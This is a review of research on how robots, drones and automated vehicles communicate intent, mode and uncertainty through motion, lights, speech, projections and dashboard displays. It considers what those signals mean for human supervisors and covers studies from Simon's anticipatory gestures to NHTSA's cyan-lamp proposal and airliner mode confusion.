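A designer can create anticipation by adding a movement before the action or by showing the most revealing part of the action earlier. In *Anticipation in Robot Motion*, Gielniak and Thomaz (2011) took the second approach with the robot Simon's gestures, such as waving, pointing and bowing. Each gesture has a pose that identifies it, like the raised palm that means "stop". Their program tracks which way the robot's palm faces, groups similar moments together and takes the largest group as the revealing pose. It then finds a shorter route to that pose from the start of the gesture.

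In one experiment, 82 people watched videos of six gestures, in original or altered versions, and stopped each video as soon as they could name the gesture. Counting only correct answers, people stopped the altered versions an average of 697 milliseconds sooner. Another 210 people watched videos that ended at set points. The altered gestures were easier to recognise only when the video ended between 40 and 100 per cent of the way to the revealing pose. Before that, viewers had seen too little of either version, and afterwards both were clear.

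These gestures have conventional meanings, which many working movements lack. When the researchers showed people single frames from 13 gestures, at most 25 per cent recognised reaching from any one frame, while up to 94 per cent recognised bowing. Reaching looks much like putting something down if the viewer cannot see which way the hand is moving. Showing a pose earlier may therefore help people less with an arm that sorts parts than with one that signals to them.

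In *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014) tested anticipation on small drones that work near people. In their version, the drone first flies away from its target for 30 per cent of the distance it has to cover. Flying back over that stretch makes its path about 60 per cent longer, although they report an increase of 33 per cent. They also tested easing, in which the drone speeds up and slows down smoothly, and curved paths instead of straight ones.

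In the first experiment, 85 people watched ten short videos of a virtual drone in a warehouse. Each person saw one of the eight possible combinations of the three changes, including plain flight. They paused each video when they thought they knew where the drone was going, then chose from four answers. Across all the videos, easing raised a combined score for speed and accuracy, and anticipation lowered it. Curving and easing together raised the score when the drone had to avoid a person. No change or combination made people significantly more accurate than plain flight, though easing and anticipation together came close (p = 0.071).

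Szafir and colleagues think anticipation did badly because the longer path slowed people's answers. The score may understate its value to a supervisor, because it depends on the time since the video began rather than the time left to stop the drone before it arrives. If a drone starts by backing away, a supervisor may take longer to work out its target and still have more time to act.

In the second experiment, 24 participants watched a real drone make two flights past targets around a room. One flight was plain and the other used the changes that had scored best for each type of movement. Participants believed that a different operator flew the drone each time. They preferred the operator of the modified flight, found the motion more natural and felt safer. The reported results are all ratings, so they do not show whether people could better predict where the real drone would go. The comparison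 is also a little uncertain because this type of drone tilts to accelerate, which hints at its direction. The tilting was more noticeable in the plain flight, which may have reduced the difference between the flights.

In *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015) added explicit signals to drones. Three of their designs improved both speed and accuracy compared with no signal.

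A cue's duration matters more in repetitive work. An arm that looks at its target for one extra second before each of 300 picks an hour loses five minutes every hour. The same delay may be worthwhile before a rare movement close to someone's head.

### Showing what the robot cannot do

A failed action can be as hard to interpret as a planned one. If an arm grips a cup that is too heavy and then stops, an observer can't tell whether it is broken, waiting or calculating. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed motion that shows both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't. With the cup, the hand stays still while the elbow rises, as if the arm were straining to lift.

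Their planner starts with the movement that the hand would have made if the task had been possible. The hand cannot make it, so the planner looks for a way to make the elbow, shoulder and base move in that direction instead. It chooses the motion with the lowest cost:

cost = −Σ |v| × |u| × (cos θ)^k

In this formula, u is the movement the hand would have made, v is the movement of another point on the robot, and θ is the angle between the two. The sum covers all the other points. The cost falls as these points move further, which makes the motion easier to notice, and as their direction gets closer to that of u. A higher k gives direction more weight. The planner also favours smooth motion and avoids collisions.

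Suppose the hand should have lifted the cup 20 centimetres. The elbow could rise 10 centimetres straight up, or move 14 centimetres at 45 degrees, which raises it almost as far but also swings it sideways. With k = 1, the costs are nearly equal, at −200 and −198. With k = 3, which Kwon and colleagues used for their final set of tasks, the costs are −200 and −99, so the straight lift is clearly the better choice for the planner. When the researchers tried k = 1 on the lifting task, the elbow made an exaggerated inward twist.

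Using other parts of the body to imitate the hand gave recognisable motions for all five tasks the researchers tried: lifting a cup, pushing a shelf forwards, pushing it sideways, opening a locked cabinet and turning a locked door handle. More obvious ways to imitate success worked badly. When the planner copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down. When it copied how the elbow and shoulder would have moved in a successful push of a shelf, the robot swung to the left.

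In the full display, the robot makes the attempt, reverses it and repeats it twice. Kwon and colleagues found that people watching videos of the robot identified its goal and the cause of failure significantly better with this display than when the robot only repeated the failed action. Viewers also rated the robot more favourably and were more willing to work with it again. Knowing the cause helps a supervisor choose a remedy, such as emptying the cup or unlocking the cabinet. But the method applies only when the hand gets stuck, and the robot has to detect the problem before it can display it.

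A reaction after a failure also improves people's opinion of a robot. In Takayama and colleagues' experiment, viewers rated the PR2's intelligence and competence at 4.72 out of 7 when it reacted to outcomes and 3.86 when it did not. Success had almost the same effect, raising the rating from 3.86 to 4.74. The researchers conclude that a reaction helps whether or not the robot succeeds.

Thinking more highly of a robot that reacts correctly to the outcome of its action is partly justified, because the reaction shows that the robot can recognise the outcome. But reacting does not make the robot any better at the task itself, such as opening a door, and a supervisor who takes the reaction as a sign of general competence may trust the robot beyond its ability.

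### Implied feelings and abilities

Some animation principles developed for film characters with feelings carry over to robots. For *ELEGNT*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a robotic desk lamp at Apple, inspired by the lamps in Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* It has a six-jointed arm and a head that contains a light, a projector and a camera. The researchers describe its movement as a balance between two aims, F + γE, where F measures how well the lamp does its task, E measures how well it expresses intention, attention, attitude and emotion, and γ sets the weight of expression. The formula is only a framework, since the researchers and animators designed the movements by hand.

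People from inside the company watched videos of six tasks, each in a functional version (γ = 0) and an expressive one. Of the 30 recruits, 21 gave usable responses. In three practical tasks, the lamp lit an object for a photograph, projected instructions, or reported that it could not reach a place the user had pointed out. In three social tasks, it played music, chatted, or reminded someone to drink water. Viewers rated each version from 0 to 100 on six qualities, including how intelligent, engaging and humanlike the robot seemed.

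The expressive versions averaged 56.16 and the functional ones 28.77. The gap was widest in the social tasks, where the expressive lamp scored significantly higher on every quality. Two of those tasks favored the expressive lamp because the functional one played music and chatted without moving. In the practical tasks, the expressive lamp did not score significantly higher on perceived intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact with the robot. The statistical tests also treated hundreds of ratings from the same 21 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

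The viewers' comments show why expression can be a drawback in practical work. In the photography task, one person found the expressive lamp less "predictable" and another found it less "steady". When the lamp could not reach its target, it hesitated, stretched, looked back at the user and shook its head before giving the spoken error message. One viewer warned that people would grow impatient with this once the novelty wore off, and another thought the show of effort looked fake. The same objection could apply to Kwon and colleagues' rising elbow, since it does not help to lift the cup. Unlike the head shake, though, the elbow movement points in the direction of the task and so gives the viewer specific information.

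Gaze can also suggest abilities a robot lacks. A supervisor who sees a robot's head turn towards a person may assume the robot has detected that person, but a designer can animate a head that has no camera, or one whose camera isn't used to avoid collisions. One viewer of the lamp made the opposite mistake, dismissing its glance at some notes as fake because the head seemed to have no camera.

Exaggeration also has both benefits and drawbacks. In Gielniak and Thomaz's storytelling experiments, Simon acted out one of Aesop's fables while a narrator told it. Participants who saw only exaggerated gestures rated them as more engaging than those who saw only ordinary ones did (5.24 compared with 3.53 out of 7), but less realistic (2.87 compared with 4.21). In a memory test, 54 people correctly recalled 74 to 89 per cent of the words tied to exaggerated gestures, depending on the question, and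 37 to 67 per cent of those tied to ordinary ones. These results are good for storytelling, but a supervisor would more often need to know how far an arm will actually swing, which exaggeration makes harder to judge.

### What researchers have measured

Schulz and colleagues searched two databases for experiments in which people watched or worked with robots that used animation techniques, and found 27 articles. They grouped them by what the researchers had studied, with some articles in more than one group:

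| What the researchers studied | Articles |
|---|---|
| Which emotion people saw in the robot | 9 |
| What people thought of the robot's qualities | 9 |
| A hypothesis specific to one robot or situation | 8 |
| Whether an idea was worth developing (pilot studies) | 3 |
| Where people thought the robot was looking | 2 |

Schulz and colleagues conclude that animation techniques generally improve people's experience of robots and can help people understand what a robot intends to do. The table supports the first claim more strongly, because most of the articles grouped by a common aim are about emotions or impressions. None of the groups is about whether people stop or correct a robot at the right time.

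The principles most relevant to intent also received little attention. Eight articles used secondary action, a smaller movement that accompanies the main one, often to show emotion. Only two used anticipation, two used exaggeration, and none used staging or timing. The search missed some relevant work, including Szafir and colleagues' 2014 drone experiments, because the database entries did not mention animation.

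Most of the experiments took place with a robot in the room, and only six used video. However, video was the main method in several of the experiments most relevant to intent, including those with the PR2, the stuck robot arm and Simon's anticipatory gestures. Video lets researchers show everyone the same movement without putting anyone at risk. But viewers have a fixed view and nothing else to do, whereas a supervisor may be watching several machines or doing another job.

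Twenty-four of the 27 articles reported laboratory studies. Schulz and colleagues call for longer tests in everyday settings of whether animated movement stays effective or becomes annoying. Someone who works beside the same robot every day might learn to rely on its head turn before each reach, or might stop noticing it.

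## Lights, words, sounds and projected paths on robots and vehicles

People have to infer what a robot will do next from its path and gestures. Designers can also add a lamp, screen, loudspeaker or projector to signal the next action directly. Roboticists call these explicit channels and treat motion as an implicit one. The lights, displays or sounds that an automated vehicle uses to signal to other road users make up its external human–machine interface (eHMI).

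### What each channel can show

A lamp can show a handful of states, such as working, faulty or turning left, by varying its colour, rhythm and position. People can see it from far away, and from every side if it wraps around the whole machine. But most light codes are arbitrary, so a pulsing white strip means little to someone who has not learned the code. Red is easier to understand because people already know from traffic lights and household devices that it signals trouble.

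A written message can name almost any action, but the reader has to know the language, stand on the right side of the machine and be close enough to read it. Speech reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but traffic or machinery can drown it out, and someone who misses an announcement cannot look back at it. Words for directions can also confuse people. If a robot facing a person announces that it is turning left, the person has to remember that the robot's left is on their own right.

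| Channel | What it can show | Who can perceive it | What people must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | A few states or directions | Anyone with a clear view, even far away | The code, unless it is a familiar one |
| Text | Almost any action or reason | People near the display and in front of it | The language |
| Speech | Almost any action or reason | People within earshot, wherever they are looking | The language |
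| Beeps and melodies | That something is happening, and roughly where | People within earshot | The code |
| Path projected on the floor | The route ahead | People who can see that stretch of floor | Very little |
| Path in augmented reality | The route, even through the air or behind objects | Only people with a suitable device | Very little |

A robot with a projector can draw its route on the floor to show people whether the line crosses the spot where they are standing. Drones can't use this method because they have no floor to draw on. Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mirror Skin* that lighting also limits the method, and that objects or people can block the view of the projection.

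Augmented reality avoids both problems by adding virtual objects to what a person sees through a headset. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, tried this with a drone working near people. Their designs included the flight path ahead, an arrow and a virtual eye that looked where the drone was going. With several of the designs, people did their own task significantly more efficiently than when they had only the direction the drone was facing to guide them. Augmented reality is a poor way to address passers-by because they would need extra equipment, but an employer can give a supervisor a headset.

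Wagmann and colleagues put the display on the robot. If the robot is about to touch a person's shoulder, its hand shows a live picture of that shoulder, as if in a mirror. A small portrait of the robot or the person shows which of them should move first. A lamp would need a complicated code to convey the same information. Twelve people tried the display in virtual reality, and they understood more quickly and accurately where and how the touch would happen than when the robot used gestures and gaze.

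### Four channels on one robot

Most experiments test one kind of signal, which makes results hard to compare. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds on the same robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. For body motion, Spot leaned or moved its arm in the direction it was about to turn, stretched forwards before moving ahead, and bowed, crouched or sat to give way. Lights on an added display showed a direction or that the robot was giving way. Text and speech used the same short phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT".

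The researchers, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, recruited 210 people online. Each person watched ten of the 78 clips, each about ten seconds long, of Spot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. They predicted Spot's next action by choosing from six answers: turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay stopped, or something else.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence (1–7) |
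|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
| Body motion | about 44% | about 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | not significantly different from no signal |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Every signal produced significantly more correct predictions than no signal. For comparison with the first row, random guessing among six answers would be correct about 17 per cent of the time. Viewers who saw no signal were usually wrong, yet their average confidence was above the midpoint of the scale.

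Body motion tripled the share of correct answers while confidence fell slightly. Takayama and colleagues found the reverse with the PR2, whose show of forethought made viewers more confident but no more accurate. Spot's result is probably better for a supervisor, who should keep watching when unsure. However, the averages do not show whether viewers were less confident about the answers they got wrong.

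The high score for text partly reflects the wording of the test. A viewer who read "TURNING LEFT" only had to pick the answer "Turn Left". Other phrases took more thought, such as "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING", which describes the pedestrian and left the viewer to infer that Spot would wait. This inference may account for some of the errors.

Some clips combined two signals that agreed, such as a lean to the left and a left-hand light. People were no more accurate with two signals than with a single explicit one, although their confidence rose to about 6.1 when two explicit signals agreed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that following several channels at once may take extra mental effort. A second channel could still help in a noisy warehouse, where someone may miss the first, but viewers of a short, clear video are unlikely to miss a signal.

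In other clips the signals contradicted each other, for example when the text indicated a right turn while Spot's body turned left. Confidence was lower than when the signals agreed, especially if the body contradicted an explicit signal, but it did not fall below the level with no signal. People's ratings of their trust in Spot to move safely dropped only slightly and did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. This is worrying for supervision, because a robot that signals one turn and begins another may well have a fault.

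Cohen and colleagues warn that online video may exaggerate the benefits of explicit signals. They enlarged the display to make it easy to see in every clip, and viewers had nothing else to attend to. They used one type of robot and did not optimise its movements for legibility, so more legible movements could narrow the gap between body motion and text.

### From the screen to a museum

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, measured how much changes when people watch a real robot. In some trials, a wheeled platform signalled only with an LED strip. In others, a small humanoid robot, NAO, rode on the platform and used speech, gestures and head direction.

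The researchers designed five messages for each version: idle, request for attention, turn, error and blocked path. To signal a turn, the strip showed a yellow light sweeping sideways, like a car's indicator, while NAO turned its head, pointed and said "Turning left." For an error, the strip pulsed red, while NAO shook its head, crossed its arms and said that something had gone wrong.

The online study used answers from 97 people, who could replay the videos. Another 139 people watched the live robot at the Deutsches Museum in Munich, in groups of 5 to 30. Screens and boards kept other visitors from distracting them. A hidden experimenter steered the robot and triggered its signals by remote control. After each message, people chose its meaning from a list.

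| Message | Correct with lights | Correct with NAO |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

These figures combine both settings. Lights did well only for the error, where people could rely on the familiar meaning of red. The sweeping yellow light did badly even though it copied a signal drivers see every day, perhaps because people do not expect an indicator on an indoor robot.

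The overall score for correct interpretation fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. Schreiter and colleagues suggest noise, distractions and varied viewing angles as likely causes. Different people took part in each setting, and the museum visitors could not replay anything. NAO's overall score of 0.55 is lower than its results for individual messages imply, which suggests that the researchers calculated the two differently. These problems make the size of the drop less certain than its direction.

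In the blocked-path scene, 77 per cent of people classed the red lights as an error, compared with 54 per cent when NAO spoke and pointed at the obstacle and 28 per cent when it only pointed. The lights' higher score is largely due to the list of answers, which did not include a blocked path. Someone who heard NAO ask for the way to be cleared could reasonably have answered that it wanted attention. The red pulse was also similar to the one for an internal error, so a supervisor who saw it would know that something was wrong but would have to find out what, whereas NAO's sentence gave both the problem and the remedy.

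Schreiter and colleagues recommend simple lights for the robot's status and a combination of speech, gaze and gesture for its intentions. Their experiment cannot show which of the three matters most for announcing a turn, because the humanoid robot NAO used them all together.

### Informing road users without instructing them

Automated vehicles can use the same channels, but they move faster and meet far more strangers. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications on external interfaces from 2014 to 2025. Lights were the most common design, appearing in 163 publications, followed by displays with 153. Other designs gave cars animated eyes, projected crossings onto the road or sent signals to devices that pedestrians carried. Pedestrians featured in 424 publications, drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51.

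Researchers broadly agree that a message should describe the vehicle's state or intention and leave people to decide what to do. If a car stops at a crossing and displays "WALK", that may be good advice for the person directly in front, but a second pedestrian could read it while another car is approaching in the next lane. "STOPPING" would be true for both pedestrians. Still, participants in some experiments have preferred direct instructions, and carmakers have tried them. One Audi concept used a laser to spell out "Stop!" to pedestrians.

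Researchers disagree about whether vehicles need explicit signals. Sceptics argue that pedestrians already judge a car mainly by its speed and braking, and that another signal competes for their attention. Supporters reply that braking can be ambiguous, since a car may slow to give way or simply out of caution. They add that an interface can replace eye contact with a driver and show things that motion cannot, such as whether the car is driving itself.

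Tran and colleagues think that whether a signal helps depends on the situation and the person. A signal may add little at a junction with traffic lights but help in a car park where nobody has a clear right of way. Children and people with disabilities may benefit more than experienced road users. They also note that results tend to favour external interfaces in virtual reality experiments but are more mixed in tests with physical prototypes. Only ten of the publications they reviewed covered real deployments or on-road tests, and 14 covered malfunctions, misleading signals and similar problems.

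### The same light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested one interface on several kinds of road user. In a virtual street, 40 people aged 21 to 30 each took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver. Pedestrians walked freely, cyclists pedalled a stationary bicycle and drivers used a steering wheel and pedals. In half of the 18 scenes, the automated cars had a cyan light band on all four sides, which blinked when a car was giving way. Some scenes included bystanders or people whose paths crossed the participant's.

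The light improved people's ratings in every role. Perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. Mental demand fell from 10.24 to 7.81 out of 20. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three roles, because the benefit did not differ significantly between them on most measures.

Behaviour changed less consistently. Drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner with the light, but cyclists entered about 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians' timing did not change significantly. The cyclists had the right of way over the turning cars, so the delay was a disadvantage to them. They may have been waiting for the light, which would fit participants' complaints that it came on too late. Colley and colleagues recommend showing the signal earlier, about three to five seconds before the car arrives.

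The study tested how well people use a light whose meaning they have just read, so it is weak evidence that the light is intuitive. The researchers write that they did not explain the light's meaning, but participants read in the introductory text, which is in the appendix, that the strip would blink when a car intended to let them cross.

The experiment also does little to answer the objection that people may rely too much on the signal. Every blinking car gave way, so participants never met a false or contradictory signal. In the pedestrian scenes, ordinary cars in the far lane did not stop, so a person who took the blinking light to mean that the whole road was safe could have walked in front of one. The main behavioural measures were timing and gaze, which do not show how closely people checked the second lane.

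Another objection is that people may not know who the signal is for, since a light on all four sides is visible to everyone, including people the car is not giving way to. In the scenes with crossing paths, an automated car stopped for the participant while a cyclist kept going, and the light still improved ratings. But the light was always meant for the participant, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone else thinks it is meant for them.

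### Signalling only when there is a disagreement

A vehicle could reduce distraction by staying silent when its motion is clear enough. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, designed a system that signals only when the car and the pedestrian seem to have different ideas about who will go first. It starts by estimating how much the pedestrian would have to change speed to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car:

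a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Here, d is the pedestrian's distance from that point, v is their speed and T is the time until the car gets there. Suppose the car will arrive in 4 seconds and the pedestrian is walking at 1.2 metres per second. If the pedestrian is 6 metres away, a is 0.15 metres per second squared, so they would have to speed up to arrive at the same time as the car and will probably let it go first. If they are 3 metres away, a is about −0.23, so they would have to slow down and will probably cross before the car.

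The system makes the same calculation from the pedestrian's side to judge what the car's motion implies. If both sides seem to be waiting, for instance, the car displays a signal to break the deadlock. Sun and colleagues used 275 real encounters, filmed by drones above urban junctions, to find the boundary between going first and giving way. Their classifiers were about 95 per cent accurate for pedestrians' decisions and 96 per cent for vehicles'.

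In virtual reality, people crossed more efficiently and spent less time looking away at the signal than with an interface that came on at a fixed distance, with no loss of safety. On a real street, a second pedestrian with a different intention would see a signal meant for the first, because the calculation compares the car with only one person. A dark display could also mean either that everyone agrees or that the car has failed to detect someone.

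### From many concepts to a few permitted lamps

According to Tran and colleagues, research and concept cars include animated eyes, smiles, text and projected crossings, while the cars companies put on the road mostly use simple lights, displays and sounds. Regulators permit even fewer signals. Much of the limit comes from existing lighting rules, which were written for ordinary cars. For example, a United Nations regulation allows vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road. Singapore requires automated vehicles to use distinctive lighting to show that they are in automated mode.

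Waymo has gone further than most companies in adding signals to its driverless taxis. In 2020 it fitted an LED dome to the roof that displayed identifiers to help passengers find their car. By 2023 the dome could also warn other road users that a pedestrian was crossing or that passengers were getting in or out, and alert cyclists that a door was about to open. A melody helps passengers with low vision locate the car. In 2025 Waymo added the reversing beeps that the law required. These messages describe the situation around the car, in line with the consensus that vehicles should not tell people what to do.

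Mercedes-Benz chose a much simpler signal for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. Turquoise lamps in the front and rear lights and the door mirrors glow steadily while the system is driving. Mercedes-Benz says this lets police see whether the driver is allowed to do something other than drive. The lamps show only the car's mode, so a pedestrian cannot tell from them whether it is about to stop.

The legal status of these lamps varies from place to place. Germany allowed them by special exemption. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced a permit to test them on Californian freeways and another to fit them to production cars in Nevada from the 2026 model year. According to AutoVision News, the Californian permit was valid for two years, and the Nevada permit lasts until the state changes its law.

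By then turquoise self-driving lamps had spread in China, where Li Auto had introduced them in 2022. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the industry ministry ordered carmakers to stop fitting them. The national lighting standard permits only white, yellow, amber and red lights on the outside of a car. Road users had also complained that some of the lamps were too bright or sat at eye level. The ministry had not yet decided what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars already fitted with them.

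The United States is moving in the opposite direction. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 the road safety agency NHTSA proposed allowing cyan marker lamps on automated vehicles. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, explains that the lamps would be optional. A car could have four to eight, all of which would have to shine steadily and switch on and off together. They could light up only while nobody was expected to watch the road. The public had until 25 November to comment on the draft, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels*.

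The condition about watching the road matters most for supervision. If the same lamp also came on during partial automation, a police officer who saw a driver reading a phone could not tell whether the driver was neglecting a duty. But because the US lamps would be optional, a car without a cyan light could still be driving itself.

A driverless truck that breaks down has nobody on board to put out warning devices, so Aurora mounts flashing beacons on the cab instead. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?* describes the company's figures for three months of use, in which 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles. The beacons were on for nearly ten hours in total, and Aurora reported no crashes during that time, but ten hours is far too short to show how often a rare collision would happen.

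### What carries over to supervisors

If a light comes on only after a car has stopped, anyone nearby can already see what it signals. Early signals matter at least as much to supervisors as to bystanders, because supervisors also need time to act.

The rule against giving bystanders instructions applies only partly to supervisors. Like bystanders, supervisors need to know what the machine is doing, in their case to judge whether to step in. But the main argument against instructing bystanders is that a vehicle cannot determine who will read the message or what else is coming towards them. A Level 3 car's takeover request goes to one person, the driver, who has the controls and a duty to respond.

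Abstract codes are more practical for supervisors, who can be trained to read them, than for the public in a city, where not every visitor can be taught what a sweeping yellow light means. Even trained warehouse workers may forget a fault signal they see only twice a year, or confuse codes when they move between robots from different makers. Plain words are safer for rare messages if the supervisor has time to read or hear them.

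Higher ratings for safety and trust are a much less useful measure of success for supervisors than for pedestrians. A pedestrian benefits from feeling at ease in front of a car that reliably gives way, but a supervisor who feels equally at ease may stop checking whether the machine's signal matches its movement. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that people do not become especially wary when the signal and movement disagree, so supervisors may need specific training to treat a mismatch as a reason to intervene.

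Participants in these experiments were never asked to stop or correct the machine, so the results do not show whether a supervisor who reads "TURNING LEFT" would realise in time that left is the wrong way.

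## Dashboard displays of mode, plan and uncertainty

On a straight road, a car can move the same way for several seconds whether its steering assistance is on or off, so the driver needs the dashboard to tell which mode it is in. Much of what researchers know about mode confusion, or being wrong about which mode a system is in, comes from airliners, where pilots supervised computers long before drivers did.

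### How pilots lose track of modes

The psychologist Donald Norman traced mode errors to devices in which the same action has different effects in different modes. In a simple text editor, a key might type a letter in one mode and delete a line in another. A user who has lost track of the mode does no harm until they press a key. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that this account is too narrow for modern cockpits, where the mode can change while the pilots do nothing and their mistake may be a failure to step in.

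Systems gain modes as designers add options for different circumstances. Pilots of the aircraft that Sarter and Woods studied had at least five ways to change altitude. The flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route, also changes mode without a command when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or when the pilot is about to put the aircraft into an unsafe state.

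Some modes also look alike on the display. In one cockpit, pilots used the same display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent. The settings for 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same, so pilots had to check a separate label to know which the aircraft would follow. At a landing speed of 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is only about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who confused the two could descend four times as fast as intended.

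Before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, selecting a lower altitude had the side effect of switching it to OPEN DESCENT mode. Pilots often started this mode by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling a knob. But this aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, and in that phase selecting a lower altitude was enough. The mode ignored the programmed altitude limits and put the engines at idle, so the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending steeply.

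Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to its earlier target, and so did not expect or look for a mode change. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late to recover because the engines were at idle.

Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that tested their knowledge of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65 per cent did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they left it on. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was just following the standard procedure. Later, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do this, and 14 believed that at least one inappropriate method would work.

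The researchers designed the mission to expose gaps in knowledge, so these figures do not measure how often pilots become confused on ordinary flights. The results do show that the display is not the only problem, because a few pilots could describe the active modes after the aborted take-off but had not used that knowledge during it. Sarter and Woods therefore recommend better training and fewer modes as well as clearer displays. They suggest signalling mode changes through sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are often busy. They also suggest showing a history of recent commands and the system's behaviour, which could help a pilot work out how the aircraft got into its current mode.

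### From a button press to a mistaken belief

Cars have fewer modes than airliners, but drivers can lose track of them in much the same way. Suppose a driver on a motorway presses a button that turns on both steering assistance and speed control. The driver accelerates to pass a lorry, then releases the pedal, and the car returns to its set speed. A minute later, the driver brakes briefly when another car cuts in. This time the speed control stays off after the driver releases the pedal, but the steering assistance stays on.

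A car's speed control is off, but the car hardly slows because the road is going downhill, and the steering wheel still turns by itself in the bends. A dashboard icon changed colour, but the driver missed it while watching a car that cut in. The driver believes that the speed control is still on, as it was after passing a lorry, and expects the car to brake for a queue at the bottom of the hill. Automatic emergency braking may still prevent a collision or make it less severe, but it is a last resort.

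The original UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, treat the two pedals differently. Speed control must resume after the driver has used the accelerator. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control must stay off until the driver takes a separate action. This is a sensible precaution because a driver who brakes may have seen a danger that the car has missed, but it also means that the mode changes just when the driver needs to watch the traffic.

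### What each kind of display can contribute

A dashboard can help with different steps of an intervention, depending on what it shows.

| What the dashboard shows | Step it mainly helps with | What the driver may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode and who is responsible | Understanding what the car is doing and deciding who has to act | Whether the car can handle the road ahead |
| Detected objects | Noticing that the car has missed something | Which objects the car will respond to |
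| Planned manoeuvre | Understanding what will happen next | Why the car is going to do it |
| Reason for an action | Deciding whether to step in | Whether the car's response will be enough |
| Uncertainty | Noticing that the road needs attention | What the danger is |

None of these directly helps the driver act, which is the last step. A display can do that by showing which control to use, for example with a picture of hands on a steering wheel.

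A display of the active mode does not necessarily show who is responsible. A green steering wheel icon may show that the car is steering, but not whether the driver still has to watch the road. A short message such as "Keep watching the road" makes the duty clear even to drivers who do not know the levels of automation.

Drawings of detected objects are easy to misread because detection is only the first step. The software also has to estimate how each object is moving, determine whether it is in the car's way and choose a response. If a broken-down van is standing partly on the hard shoulder, the car may draw it on the screen but classify it as outside the lane and keep going at the same speed. A driver who sees the van on the screen may wait for the car to slow down.

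An object missing from the screen can be more informative than one that appears on it. If a motorcycle is ahead but not on the screen, the driver has good reason to doubt that the car will brake for it. But to notice this, the driver has to compare the screen with the road, which takes time and attention. A designer could instead highlight the vehicle that is currently determining the car's speed, or mark the point where the car plans to stop. These displays show more directly what the driver needs to know, provided they match what the software will do.

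### Saying what the car is doing or why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) compared three kinds of spoken message in a driving simulator in which the car could brake automatically. Before it braked, one group of drivers heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third heard both.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason for its actions drove better, and drivers preferred this kind of message. Those who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings.

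A likely explanation is that drivers can feel a car braking, so announcing it adds little, while "Obstacle ahead" tells them where to look. This may not apply to actions that drivers can't feel or see in advance. For example, "Moving left" before a lane change gives the driver time to check the left-hand lane. The experiment also measured how well people drove with automatic braking, which is different from deciding whether to overrule a car that has been steering itself for an hour.

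### Showing that the car is unsure

A driver who knows that the car may soon be unable to drive itself can prepare to take over. In a 2013 simulator experiment on driving in snow, Helldin and colleagues continuously showed one group of drivers how able the car was to drive itself. When these drivers needed to take control, they did so faster than a group without the display. They also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the automation less.

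Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Participants did other tasks while the simulated car drove. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time left before they would hit something) than those who did not. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the automation's fallibility, but they trusted it more.

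In both experiments, showing uncertainty helped drivers respond, but it raised trust in one and lowered it in the other. Either change could bring trust closer to the car's actual reliability, so the response times are stronger evidence than the trust ratings.

The effect on gaze is harder to judge. An uncertainty display could help Level 3 drivers choose when to look up, but a Level 2 driver who watches the road only when the display shows uncertainty is neglecting the job of supervising. This is especially risky because the display can show only the uncertainty that the car can measure. Software can detect that heavy snow has degraded the camera image, but if it classifies the side of a white lorry as sky, the display may show no uncertainty.

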